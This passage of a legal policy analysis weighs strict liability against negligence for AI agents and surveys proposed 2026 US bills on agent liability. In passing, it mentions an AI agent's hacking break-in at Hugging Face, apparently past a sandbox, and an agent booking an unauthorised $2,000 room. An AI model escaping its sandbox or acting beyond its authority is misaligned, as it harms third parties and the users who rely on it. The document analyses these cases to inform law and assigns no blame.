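Weil's main argument for strict liability is that courts applying negligence consider the precautions someone took but not the decision to engage in the activity at all. Suppose the heating agent, with every reasonable control in place, saves the owner $500 a year but leaves the tenants with $800 of expected damage. Counting the tenants' losses, it would be better to go back to an ordinary thermostat. A careful owner has a financial reason to switch under strict liability but not under negligence, where it does not pay for the remaining damage. Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court cannot identify a precaution that should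 have been taken.

Ramakrishnan answers that choosing to use something too dangerous can itself be negligent. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer responded to a claim over its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented that behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

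This is a good answer when the remaining risk is large. It is less convincing for the $300 difference in the example, which a jury is unlikely to notice, let alone call careless. Such small losses could add up across thousands of buildings, so Weil has the better argument on this point.

Weil also proposes punitive damages for accidents that reveal a much greater danger. If a model does $1 million of damage in a way that could easily have caused a disaster nobody could pay for, the developer would pay extra for having run that risk. The proposal aims to charge developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, which neither negligence nor ordinary strict liability does. Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

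Both writers are mainly concerned with developers of powerful general-purpose models, and some of Ramakrishnan's arguments apply poorly to deployers. An insurer can cover $500,000 of burst pipes, and the owner keeps most of the benefit from cheaper heating. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend for such owners than for developers. But if it applies only to AI, an owner might keep a human caretaker even when the agent would freeze fewer pipes, because the owner would be liable for all of the agent's accidents but only for the caretaker's careless ones.

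Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider imposing extra damages on a developer, and personal liability on its directors, if it causes a catastrophe after leaving out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the harm. "Plausibly" is a much lower standard than "probably", so this rule would remove most of the difficulty of proving causation. It would also give every developer a strong reason to find out what precautions its competitors use. But a precaution that suits one developer's product could be pointless in another's, so courts would have to be careful about which developers they treat as comparable.

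### Bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would affect agents more directly, though none was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Main requirement | Effect on the owner of the apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced on 1 October 2026 | Developers must have reasonable safeguards against hacking by their agents, and operators face liability for reckless damage | None, unless the agent hacks something |
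| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Introduced on 21 July 2026, then sent to the Senate Commerce Committee | Agents that act for consumers on large platforms must meet duties of loyalty, care and record-keeping | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers must meet government safety standards and answer for unintended actions against third parties | Tenants might gain a claim against the model's developer |

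Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after the Hugging Face break-in. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that liability would be criminal as well as civil. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Of the three proposals, this comes closest to a rule about omitted controls. A court applying it to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to decide whether the sandbox was a reasonable safeguard.

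Operators would face a looser standard. They would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused hacking damage. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, and it is unclear how software could do that. Hawley has described the aim more simply, as making users liable when they deploy agents recklessly (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). On that reading, a merely careless operator would not be liable under the bill but could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

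Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mostly about competition. It would let people send their own agents to shop or manage accounts on large online platforms, which *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes as those with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the agents would have to avoid foreseeable harm, keep auditable records, and show the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these duties. Certification by a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complied. That resembles a weak safe harbour, but only for the duties in the bill, since it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. If a user asks for "a good hotel" and the agent books a $2,000 room, the user, the hotel and the agent's provider would still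 have to dispute who bears the cost under existing law.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block dangerous models, and hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the final text requires no proof of carelessness, this would be a form of strict liability, and even a careful developer would have to pay if its model hurt a third party. It is unclear from their summary how the bill would treat a model that caused harm only because a deployer had removed its limits.

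Senators have also discussed a general duty of care. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* reports that the commerce secretary could demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, although it was unclear which steps would count as reasonable. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he might not sign any of these measures. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until summer 2028.
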